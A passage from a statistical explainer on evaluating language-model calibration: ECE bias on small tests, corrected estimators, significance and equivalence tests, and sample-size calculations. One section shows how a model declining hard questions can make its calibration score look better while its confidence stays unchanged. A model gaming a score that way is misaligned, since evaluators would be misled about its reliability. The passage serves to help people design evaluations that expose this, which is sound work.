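Changes in accuracy also change the signed gap. In Cacioli's experiment, accuracy on MMLU rose from 54% to 77%, possibly because training led the model to give short answers in a clear format. That increase alone would have reduced overconfidence by 23 points. On trivia, accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, so a model with unchanged confidence would have become 7 points more overconfident. An evaluation should therefore report changes in confidence and accuracy separately.

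Researchers could instead have the model rate the same written answers before and after training, but an answer's wording can affect its rating. Kim and Kang found that models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence when it used the dataset's standard wording than when it used another accepted name, and gave the standard answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answers word for word and add a confidence rating, so that only the confidence changes.

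### Counting abstentions

If an evaluation leaves unanswered questions out of the calibration score, a model can improve its score by declining to answer. Suppose the untrained model in the earlier example, which states 95% confidence on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, starts declining every hard question and changes nothing else. The score would then cover only the easy questions, where the model's stated confidence is 5 percentage points above its accuracy.

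| | Answers everything | Declines the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap on answered questions | +30 points | +5 points |
| ECE on answered questions | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 questions | 600 | 450 |

The model now looks almost calibrated, although it states the same confidence as before in every answer it gives. Requiring a best guess and a confidence for every question would reveal the original 30-point gap. A separate run in which the model may decline should report right, wrong and declined responses as shares of all questions. The best guesses from the first run then show how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. If the model refuses to guess, its answers from before training can be used to estimate that number.

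Comparisons between models can lose questions in a similar way. Michael and colleagues dropped unreadable replies and 54 replies with phrases such as "maybe", then kept only questions that every model had answered successfully, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. The restriction makes the comparison fairer, but measuring caution requires counting hedged replies, and the remaining questions may be easier than the original set.

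Formatting failures can also make a control unreliable. On MMLU, only 66 of 498 replies from Cacioli's shuffled-label model contained a readable answer, compared with 470 from the model trained on real labels. The control's measured accuracy of 56% therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the test.

### Patterns in the results

The table assumes that the model was overconfident before training and that the test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. "Uninformative" describes a model that always states its overall accuracy. Real models can combine these patterns, for example by becoming overcautious on easy questions while staying overconfident on hard ones.

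| Measurement | Calibrated | Partly updated | Overcautious | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the gap closed (λ) | About 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Above 1 | About 1 |
| Signed gap, hard questions | About 0, or positive if the model can't recognise them | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Signed gap, easy questions | About 0, or negative if the model can't recognise them | About 0 or slightly positive | Negative | Negative |
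| Confidence on questions it almost always gets right | Close to accuracy, if the model recognises them | Close to accuracy | Well below accuracy | Same as on all other questions |
| Reliability diagram | On the diagonal | Mostly below the diagonal | Mostly above the diagonal | One point on the diagonal |
| AUROC | Above the shuffled control | Above the shuffled control | Often above the shuffled control | 0.5, like the shuffled control |
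| Brier score | Below the constant baseline | Above or below the constant baseline | Above or below the constant baseline | Same as the constant baseline |
| Best guesses on questions it would decline | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong, with few declined | Often right | Right about as often as on other questions |

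## How does a small test set distort a calibration measurement?

The patterns in the last table assume a test with enough questions that chance has little effect. On a small test, a perfectly calibrated model almost always looks miscalibrated, because the number of right answers at each confidence level differs by chance from the expected number. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counts all these chance differences as error.

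Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed its predicted risks were correct and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 deteriorations per study. For each study they drew a calibration curve, which shows the observed share of deteriorations at each predicted risk. The true curve is the diagonal, but the simulated curves scattered around it. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed share ranged from about 60% to 100%. For predicted risks below 5%, it ranged from 0% to about 30%. A researcher with only one of these studies could have concluded that the model was badly overconfident, badly underconfident or well calibrated.

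A common rule of thumb for calibration curves is to have at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. For a language model, that means 200 right and 200 wrong answers, which requires about 500 questions at 60% accuracy and 4,000 at 95%. Riley and colleagues treat the rule only as a starting point, since precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed.

### Why ECE is biased upward

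Suppose a calibrated model states 75% confidence in 20 answers. It gets 15 right on average, but exactly 15 only about 20% of the time. If it gets 13 or 17 right, its accuracy differs from its confidence by 10 percentage points. ECE takes the absolute values of these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling.

The size of the effect follows from the spread of accuracy in each bin. Suppose *N* answers fill *M* bins equally, so that each bin holds *N*/*M* answers. If the answers in a bin have probability *p* of being right, the difference between accuracy and confidence averages zero and has a standard deviation of

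$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N/M}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}$$

The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Averaging over the bins gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model should get:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx 0.8 \times \text{mean of }\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}$$

The mean of √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is about 0.40 with ten bins and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the resulting ECE alongside the average ECE of a model that is overconfident by 5 points at every level.

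| Questions | Perfectly calibrated | Overconfident by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

With 200 questions, the two models' average ECEs differ by only 0.012, while a calibrated model's ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.017 across tests, so a single test of this size is hardly enough to distinguish them. The bias is also largest for the best-calibrated models. With 5,000 questions, chance accounts for all of the calibrated model's ECE but adds almost nothing to the overconfident model's.

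### Comparing published values

ECE values from tests of different sizes are not directly comparable. In the table, the overconfident model scores 0.050 on 5,000 questions and the calibrated model scores 0.071 on 200, so a reader who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the overconfident model is better calibrated.

In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' 200-question comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human volunteer had ECEs between 0.05 and 0.09. With ten evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers and 0.04 on 600, by chance. Each model answered every question three times, but repeated answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the ECE expected by chance falls between those two figures. The differences among these four are therefore too small to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's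 ECE of 0.34 is far too large for chance to explain.

Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, which was trained for calibration, had an ECE of 0.03 on 1,000 familiar questions. That is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance with ten evenly filled bins. On 448 graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 0.16, more than three times the chance level of 0.05, so most of that error is real miscalibration.

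### How the choice of bins changes the result

The part of ECE due to chance grows with the square root of the number of bins. On 1,000 questions with evenly spread probabilities, a calibrated model scores about 0.023 with five bins, 0.032 with ten and 0.044 with twenty. Fewer bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors that cancel within a bin.

On a small test set, expected calibration error (ECE) can be too high or too low. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulating models with known true calibration error and confidence values similar to those of real image classifiers. The best number of bins increased with the size of the test set, but it also depended on the distribution of confidence and on the true pattern of errors, which researchers don't know in advance. In *Information-theoretic Generalization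 Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), Futami and Fujisawa derived upper bounds on the bias and found the number of bins that minimizes it.

The bias also depends on where the bins are placed. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal steps, while equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers. Using a version of ECE based on squared distances, Roelofs and colleagues found a smaller bias with equal-mass bins. Their simulated models were usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and only a few in each of the others.

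Language models repeat round numbers, which complicates binning. If a model states 90% in half of its answers, ten equal-mass bins split those answers among about five bins. The split adds no information about calibration, but it more than doubles the noise from those answers. Using one bin for each stated value avoids this, as long as each value occurs often enough.

The choice of estimator can change practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting the confidence of each of ten image classifiers. They chose the best correction for three classifiers when they used the standard binned version of ECE, and for seven when they used a less biased version.

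### Corrected estimators

Chance is easiest to remove from squared ECE, which averages the squared distance in each bin and is the same as the miscalibration term of the Brier score. In a bin with *n* answers, the expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The extra term arises because squaring a bin's average error multiplies each answer's error by itself, and that product is never negative. A corrected estimator keeps only the products of errors from different answers:

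$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j \in b}(y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j)$$

For a calibrated model, the errors of two separate answers are unrelated, so *T* averages zero. *T* can be negative on a single test, even though the squared error it estimates cannot be. It also doesn't correct for errors that cancel within a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, which adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had lower bias than a corrected estimator similar to *T* on their realistic, miscalibrated models, but did worse on perfectly calibrated ones. The method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Language models can violate this assumption, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it had to identify an author by age. In such a case, the method would probably stop at one bin, where ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap.

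No correction can remove the bias entirely. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that an unbiased estimator of calibration error is impossible even in the simplest setting. Their own estimator errs on the low side instead. It fits a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence on four fifths of the answers, then uses the curve on the remaining fifth to judge whether each stated confidence is too low or too high. Repeating this for each fifth gives the estimate

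$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(y_i-c_i)$$

where *s* is +1 if the curve puts accuracy above the stated confidence and −1 if it puts accuracy below. If every judgement is right, the estimate averages the true calibration error. Each wrong judgement lowers it, so on average the estimate is never too high.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on simulated outcomes for 176 real classifiers, with 915 to 10,177 cases each. Most estimators that fitted and evaluated their curve or bins on the same data overestimated absolute calibration error in 69–98% of the tests. Versions of the new estimator did so in 13–34%, and the default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate overall as the default version, while ECE with equal-width bins was less accurate. The classifiers used tabular data and most were already well calibrated,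 so the ranking may differ for language models with large calibration errors.

### A confidence interval for squared ECE

A corrected estimate still varies from test to test, so it needs a confidence interval. The usual formula, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails near perfect calibration. The square of an average shows why. If the true average is 3, the squared sample average varies roughly symmetrically around 9, and quadrupling the sample size halves its spread. If the true average is 0, the squared sample average can only be too high, and quadrupling the sample size cuts its spread to a quarter.

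In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) work out both cases for *T* and combine them in one interval. The interval contains zero only if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with a calibrated model. The square roots of its endpoints give an interval for calibration error on the ordinary scale. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, or more often, with as few as 100 answers.

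The bootstrap, a more common method, did much worse for models with small errors. It draws new test sets from the observed answers and recalculates the error each time. The observed answers already contain chance differences between confidence and accuracy, and redrawing adds more. For the calibrated model with 200 questions, ordinary ECE averages 0.07 on the original test and about 0.10 on the redrawn ones, although the true error is zero. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease and has an estimated error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the interval from their own method ran from 0% to 8.3%.

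One test measured the stated confidence of four language models on 100 questions about business ethics. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 0.37 for Llama-2-7B, 0.14 for Llama-3-8B, 0.09 for Qwen3-8B and 0.07 for Qwen3-14B. A calibrated model with about 80% accuracy would score about 0.06 on average by chance, even if its 100 answers were spread evenly over only four bins. Only Llama-2-7B was significantly miscalibrated, but this doesn't show that the other three were calibrated, because 100 questions are too few to rule out calibration errors of several percentage points.

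The theory behind the interval assumes that confidence is spread over the whole scale, with every bin gaining more answers as the test set grows and no bin holding a large share of them. A model that states 90% or 95% nearly every time doesn't meet this condition. The theory also assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and it covers squared ECE, not the absolute version that most papers report.

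### Resampling outcomes under perfect calibration

Simulation can show what ECE chance alone would produce on a particular test. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, describe a version called consistency sampling. A simple form has four steps:

1. Keep the model's stated confidence for every answer.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong at random, with a probability of being right equal to its stated confidence.
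3. Calculate ECE from these simulated outcomes, with the same bins as in the real test.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real ECE with the simulated values.

With 200 questions, ten bins and evenly spread confidence, the simulated ECE values would average about 0.07 and exceed 0.10 about one time in twenty. A measured ECE of 0.08 would then be unremarkable, while 0.15 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. The method works for any bins and any metric, and it automatically accounts for a model repeating a few confidence values.

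The simulation can show only whether the model could be perfectly calibrated. Subtracting the average simulated ECE from the measured ECE doesn't give the true calibration error, because chance adds less when the true error is large. For the model that is overconfident by 5 points, subtraction at 1,000 questions would give 0.055 − 0.032 = 0.023, less than half the true value. The simulation also assumes that answers are independent, so it understates the effect of chance when a test includes several runs on the same questions. And if a model states 100% confidence, the simulation marks that answer right every time, so a single real mistake rules out perfect calibration.

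### The Hosmer-Lemeshow and kernel tests

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which statisticians developed to check logistic regression models, also compares confidence and accuracy in bins. It divides each squared difference by the variance that chance would produce:

$$H = \sum_b \frac{n_b\,(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2}{\mathrm{conf}_b\,(1-\mathrm{conf}_b)}$$

If the model is calibrated and the bins are large, each term behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, so *H* averages about *M*. On new questions with ten bins, a value above 18.3 is significant at the 5% level. The textbook version uses a lower threshold because it tests a regression on the data used to fit it. On the earlier test of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the half-updated model would have an *H* of about 159 with two bins, far above the threshold of 6.0. But *H* doesn't show whether confidence is too high or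 too low, and it depends on how the questions are binned. For a given calibration error, it also grows with the number of questions, so even a trivial error becomes significant on a large enough test.

Kernel tests need no bins. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, pair each prediction with its real outcome and with an outcome simulated from the prediction. If the model is calibrated, the two sets of pairs have the same distribution. The test compares them with a kernel *k*, a function that is large when two confidence values are close and small when they are far apart. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the squared kernel calibration error can be estimated, up to a constant factor, by

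$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(c_i,c_j)\,(y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j)$$

This resembles *T*, except that answers count more the closer together they are, instead of counting only when they share a bin. It averages zero for a calibrated model. Its value can't be read directly as percentage points, and the test's sensitivity depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Jürgens and colleagues found one common estimator of this error noisier than the alternatives they examined.

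### How weak general tests can be

A general test looks for any departure from calibration, so it can need a very large sample to detect a small departure. Roelofs and colleagues simulated confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 and tested for miscalibration with ECE. They needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2 points. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

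*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) uses a simulation based on car insurance. Drivers had between 2 and 25 expected claims per 100 years, and the predictions varied too little between them, much like the confidence of a model that responds weakly to difficulty. In the mildest case, predictions were 10% too close to the average, so a driver with 25 expected claims was predicted to have 23.25. Delong and Wüthrich measured how much better a rising curve fitted the outcomes than the original predictions did, and simulated outcomes under perfect calibration to set the threshold for significance. With 50,000 cases, they detected the mildest miscalibration only about 60% of the time. When predictions were 30% too close to the average, they could detect it reliably with more than 10,000 cases.

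Another test needs no simulated threshold. It fits the curve on one half of the data and tests it on the other, repeating this over many random splits. Its false alarm rate was about a tenth of the nominal 5%, but it was worse at finding real errors, especially small ones.

The figure of 50,000 is partly due to the small size of the errors, which averaged about 0.3 claims per 100 years, compared with the large random variation in whether any driver makes a claim. The sample needed to detect an error is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so an error ten times as large needs about a hundredth of the cases.

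A binned test also needs more questions because it checks for every kind of departure from calibration at once. If a model is overconfident by 5 points at every level, a ten-bin test has to distinguish this from chance variation in ten separate gaps. The signed gap combines all answers into one number, so most of the chance variation cancels and the 5 points remain. For an 80% chance of detection, a chi-square test with ten bins needs about twice as many questions as a test designed for the exact pattern of miscalibration present. With 20 bins it needs 2.7 times as many, and with 100 bins about five times as many.

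In Roelofs and colleagues' simulation, confidence was off in the same direction at every level, so the 2-point error would be detectable from the signed gap with about 3,900 answers instead of more than 10,000. In the insurance simulation, a test of whether predictions vary enough would probably need about half as many cases as the general test.

A test focused on one pattern of miscalibration needs fewer examples only if the researcher chooses the pattern before looking at the results. A researcher who tries several patterns and reports the most striking one has in effect run a general test with too low a threshold for significance. A focused test can also miss other errors, as the signed gap does when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

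A nonsignificant result from either kind of test may only mean that the sample was too small. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, therefore calculate upper and lower limits for the true average at every predicted level. All the limits hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, assuming that the true average never falls as the prediction rises. On a small test set the limits are far apart, showing how much miscalibration the data cannot rule out. The researchers also use the limits for two tests, one that assumes calibration unless the data contradict it and one that requires evidence of calibration.

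## How many questions does it take to tell partial updating from full calibration?

The number depends mainly on how much overconfidence remains after training. If training has closed half of a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy, about 60 questions can reveal the remaining 15 points. If it has closed 90% of the gap, revealing the remaining 3 points takes about 1,300 questions. Showing that a model is calibrated takes slightly more, because it requires more than failing to find a gap.

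### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, at which the test wrongly flags 5% of calibrated models as miscalibrated.

The signed gap averages confidence minus outcome (*c* − *y*) over *n* answers, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(c-y)}{n}}$$

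At the 5% level, the test reports a gap if the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured value would fall short of the threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting the gap equal to (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors and solving for *n* gives

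$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(c-y)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for the difference in score between two models. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730, which is still the same order of magnitude.

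### From half updated to almost calibrated

In the earlier example, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Before training, it states 95% confidence on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, so its average signed gap is 30 points. Suppose training closes the same fraction λ of the gap on both kinds of question.

| λ | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Signed gap (points) | Variance of *c* − *y* | Questions needed |
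|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 57.5% | 15 | 0.166 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 9 | 0.156 | 151 |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 35.5% | 3 | 0.151 | 1,310 |

Most of the variance comes from chance in whether each answer is right. An answer with probability *p* of being right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for easy questions and 0.21 for hard ones, or 0.15 on average. The rest comes from the difference in overconfidence between easy and hard questions. At λ = 0.5, the model is 2.5 points too confident on easy questions and 27.5 points too confident on hard ones. Both are 12.5 points from the average of 15, which adds 0.125² = 0.016. The first row is therefore 7.84 × 0.166 / 0.15² ≈ 58.

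The variance hardly changes from row to row, so the number of questions needed depends mainly on the remaining gap. Between λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.9, the gap shrinks to a third and the number rises almost ninefold. The number also rises when the starting gap is smaller. If the model had been overconfident by only 10 points before training, detecting partial updating at λ = 0.5 would take about 470 questions instead of 58.

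Testing only hard questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because most of the remaining overconfidence is on hard questions. At λ = 0.7, the gap is 16.5 points on hard questions and 1.5 on easy ones. A test with only hard questions needs 7.84 × 0.21 / 0.165² ≈ 61 of them, compared with 151 questions for a test with both kinds. At λ = 0.9, it needs about 545 instead of 1,310.

Overconfidence on hard questions doesn't prove that training stopped too early, because a calibrated model that can't recognise those questions would also be overconfident on them. Finding the cause requires testing the model on the full mix of questions.

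### Why finding no gap is not enough

Suppose a researcher plans for λ = 0.7 and uses 151 questions, but the model is actually at λ = 0.9. The remaining 3-point gap is then about one standard error, so the test has only a 16% chance of detecting the miscalibration.

With 200 questions and a measured gap of +2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7. This result is consistent both with perfect calibration and with a model that has kept a quarter of its original overconfidence.

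To claim calibration, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin unless the data rule that out. With a margin of 3 points, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

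If the true gap is zero, the measured gap can miss on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of missing on each. The corresponding value is 1.28 instead of 0.84:

$$n = (1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times \frac{0.15}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}430$$

With 1,430 questions, the interval extends about 1.7 points on each side of the measured gap, so the model passes with a 3-point margin if its measured gap is within 1.3 points of zero. A 5-point margin would need only about 515 questions. If the model's true gap is 1 point, showing that it is within 3 points takes about 2,300 questions, because the true gap is closer to the margin.

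The margin reflects a judgement about how much miscalibration matters, and it means little if the researcher chooses it after seeing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in model behaviour, builds on an earlier method by Kaplan that fixed its equivalence bounds in advance. That method also compared two samples from the same model, where any difference found must be a false alarm.

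A model can pass an equivalence test on the signed gap if its errors cancel. In the example, a model that always states 60% would pass. Testing easy and hard questions separately would expose it, but with a 3-point margin this takes about 860 easy and 2,000 hard questions. Even then, a perfectly calibrated model that can tell easy questions from hard ones has an 80% chance of passing each test, and so only a 64% chance of passing both.

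### How precisely λ can be measured

A significance test shows that some gap remains, while λ shows what fraction of the original gap training has closed. The stated confidences are known exactly for the questions tested, so most of the uncertainty comes from the accuracy. A standard approximation for the error of a ratio gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\text{initial gap}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}\bigl[(c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}})-\lambda\,(y-c_{\text{old}})\bigr]}{n}}$$

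If training closes the same fraction of the gap on every kind of question, the expression in square brackets reduces to λ(*p* − *y*), where *p* is the true chance of being right. Its variance in the example is 0.15λ². For a 95% interval of ±0.1 and an initial gap of 30 points, the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15\,\lambda^2}{0.1^2 \times 0.3^2} \approx 640\,\lambda^2$$

The number of questions needed is 640 for a model near full calibration and 160 for one at λ = 0.5. A partly updated model's λ takes fewer questions to estimate because an error in the measured accuracy changes both the remaining gap and the original one, and these changes partly cancel in the ratio of the two gaps.

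The formula underestimates how many questions are needed if training has moved confidence unevenly. The flat model in the earlier example states 70% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Its λ is 1, but its 20-point errors in opposite directions raise the variance to 0.19. Estimating λ to within ±0.1 therefore takes about 810 questions, or about 1,020 for the model that always states 60%.

The same precision takes nine times as many questions, about 5,760, when the initial gap is 10 points. With only 640 questions, the interval would be ±0.3, so a fully calibrated model could easily appear to have a λ of 0.75 or 1.25. When the initial gap is small, the signed gap after training is more useful than λ.

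For a model near λ = 1 with an initial gap of 30 points, ±0.1 in λ corresponds to ±3 points in the signed gap. The equivalence test with a 3-point margin still needs more than twice as many questions as estimating λ to within ±0.1, because the test's confidence interval has to fit inside the margin even when chance moves the measured gap away from zero.

### The calibration slope

The calibration slope can detect confidence that is right on average but varies too little with difficulty, which the signed gap misses. Pavlou and colleagues give an approximate variance for the estimated slope *b*, based on the standard theory of logistic regression:

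$$\mathrm{var}(b) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{E(W)}{E(W)\,E(Wx^2) - [E(Wx)]^2}$$

Here *x* is the log-odds of the stated confidence, and *W* is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is small when confidence covers a wide range, because a line is easier to fit through widely spaced points.

Suppose the true log-odds of being right follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of questions then have a true chance between 27% and 73%, and overall accuracy is 50%. The model's stated log-odds are *k* times the true ones, with *k* between 0 and 1, so its confidence ranks the questions correctly but varies too little between them. For a question with a true chance of 73%, the stated confidence is 62% if *k* is 0.5, 67% if *k* is 0.7 and 71% if *k* is 0.9. The signed gap is zero for every value of *k*.

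Because the distribution is symmetric, *E*(*Wx*) is zero and the variance simplifies to 1/(*n* *E*(*Wx*²)). Numerical integration gives 0.144 for the average of *W* times the squared true log-odds, so *E*(*Wx*²) is 0.144*k*². The slope is 1/*k*, which differs from 1 by (1 − *k*)/*k*. Inserting both into the power formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.84}{0.144\,k^2} \div \frac{(1-k)^2}{k^2} = \frac{54.4}{(1-k)^2}$$

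Telling partial updating from full calibration takes about 220 questions at *k* = 0.5, 600 at 0.7 and 5,400 at 0.9. Showing that a calibrated model's slope is within 0.1 of 1 takes an equivalence test with about 5,900 questions.

The best measure depends on the fault. In the example with easy and hard questions, the half-updated model has a slope of 1.38, and detecting that with the slope would take about 360 questions instead of the 58 needed for the signed gap. The flat model's signed gap is zero, so no number of questions would reveal its fault that way, but its slope of 3.59 stands out with only about 50. (With so few questions the normal approximation is rough, so the true number could be noticeably higher.)

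The slope is also hard to estimate when confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly. Pavlou and colleagues calculate how many patients are needed to estimate a medical model's slope with a standard error of 0.15 when 10% of patients have the condition: 2,020 at an AUROC of 0.64, 860 at 0.72 and 510 at 0.80. Trained language models mostly had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.71 on new subjects, so estimating their slopes precisely would take many questions.

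### Medical rules of thumb

Medical statisticians usually recommend a minimum number of events for a validation study, where an event is a patient developing the condition. According to Pavlou and colleagues' review, Harrell recommended at least 100 events, Vergouwe at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and Collins preferably 200 events or more. Vergouwe's rule came from a power calculation for fairly large differences, such as a change of 0.1 in AUROC.

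Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) tested these rules by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. One of their examples is a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that 22% of the patients had. Assuming the model was perfectly calibrated, they simulated 1,000 studies of each size.

| Patients | Events | Average width of 95% interval, slope | Average width of 95% interval, AUROC |
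|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | about 100 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 922 | about 200 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

At 100 events, AUROC is already fairly precise, but a slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.8 or 1.2. Narrowing the slope's interval to a width of 0.2 took 2,430 patients and 531 events. In another population, where the condition was rarer, it took 3,156 patients but only 400 events, so the number of events alone is not a reliable guide to the slope's precision.

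The rules also fall short in the example with normally distributed log-odds. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the 95% interval for a calibrated model's slope is about ±0.26. The test would have a 62% chance of detecting confidence compressed to 0.7 of its proper spread. With 100 of each, the chance drops to 36%. Snell and colleagues simulated the same distribution and found that the interval for AUROC averaged 0.09 wide with 200 of each. Reducing the width to 0.05 took at least 700 of each, or 1,400 questions.

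More precision does not always justify a larger sample. Riley and colleagues calculated that they needed 949 patients to estimate their covid-19 model's calibration slope with an interval of width 0.3, and 2,137 for a width of 0.2. In simulated calibration curves, the observed risk at most levels of predicted risk varied between studies by about 5 to 15 points with 949 patients and 5 to 10 points with 2,137. They judged the larger sample hard to justify for that improvement. With 233 patients, or 100 events, the observed risk varied by 20 to 25 points.

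All these calculations require assumptions about how the predictions are distributed. Pavlou and colleagues' simplest formula, which needs only the AUROC and the share of events, understated the slope's standard error by 10–14% at an AUROC of 0.85. Their version with numerical integration was off by at most 3% and works for any distribution, but researchers have to specify that distribution in advance. Both error figures come from simulations with normally distributed log-odds, a poor match for language models that mostly repeat a few round numbers. Snell and colleagues instead recommend simulating the planned study, which works for any distribution and any metric.

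### Several answers to one question

The formulas so far assume that every answer is independent, but repeated answers to the same question usually are not. If *Q* questions have *K* answers each, and the errors *c* − *y* of two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{QK}{1+(K-1)\,\rho}$$

With *Q* = 200 questions, three answers to each, and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 600 answers give as much information as 300 independent ones. Collecting more answers per question can't raise that equivalent number above *Q*/ρ, which is 400 here.

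ρ depends on how closely the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right on each question. If the two always match, confidence and outcome differ only through luck, ρ is 0, and a repeated answer is as informative as a new question. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, but states 60% on all of them, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. Cacioli's trivia questions were close to the second case, because the model got most of them either always right or always wrong.

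In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a ρ of 1/3. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much its answers vary), because this changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions.

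Questions can also be related to one another, which reduces the information they provide. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error of accuracy on DROP was 3.05 times as large after allowing for questions that share a passage, so the 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The factor for the signed gap could differ.

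When some answers are related, researchers can keep them together by resampling whole questions or passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this for paraphrases of the same question. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for standard errors that account for related answers.

Running a test several times on the same questions can make the results look more precise than they are. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy on the 30 mathematics problems of AIME 2024, using 32 answers per problem. Over three repetitions, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points. But if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a different set of 30 problems would change the average by about 5 points. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, warns that repeated runs leave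 out this larger source of uncertainty and are no basis for comparing models.

The experiments with CalibSFT, the extra stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, also used 32 answers per AIME problem and four per question on other benchmarks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses eight mathematics benchmarks, three of which are AIME contests, so 90 problems account for three eighths of the average results.

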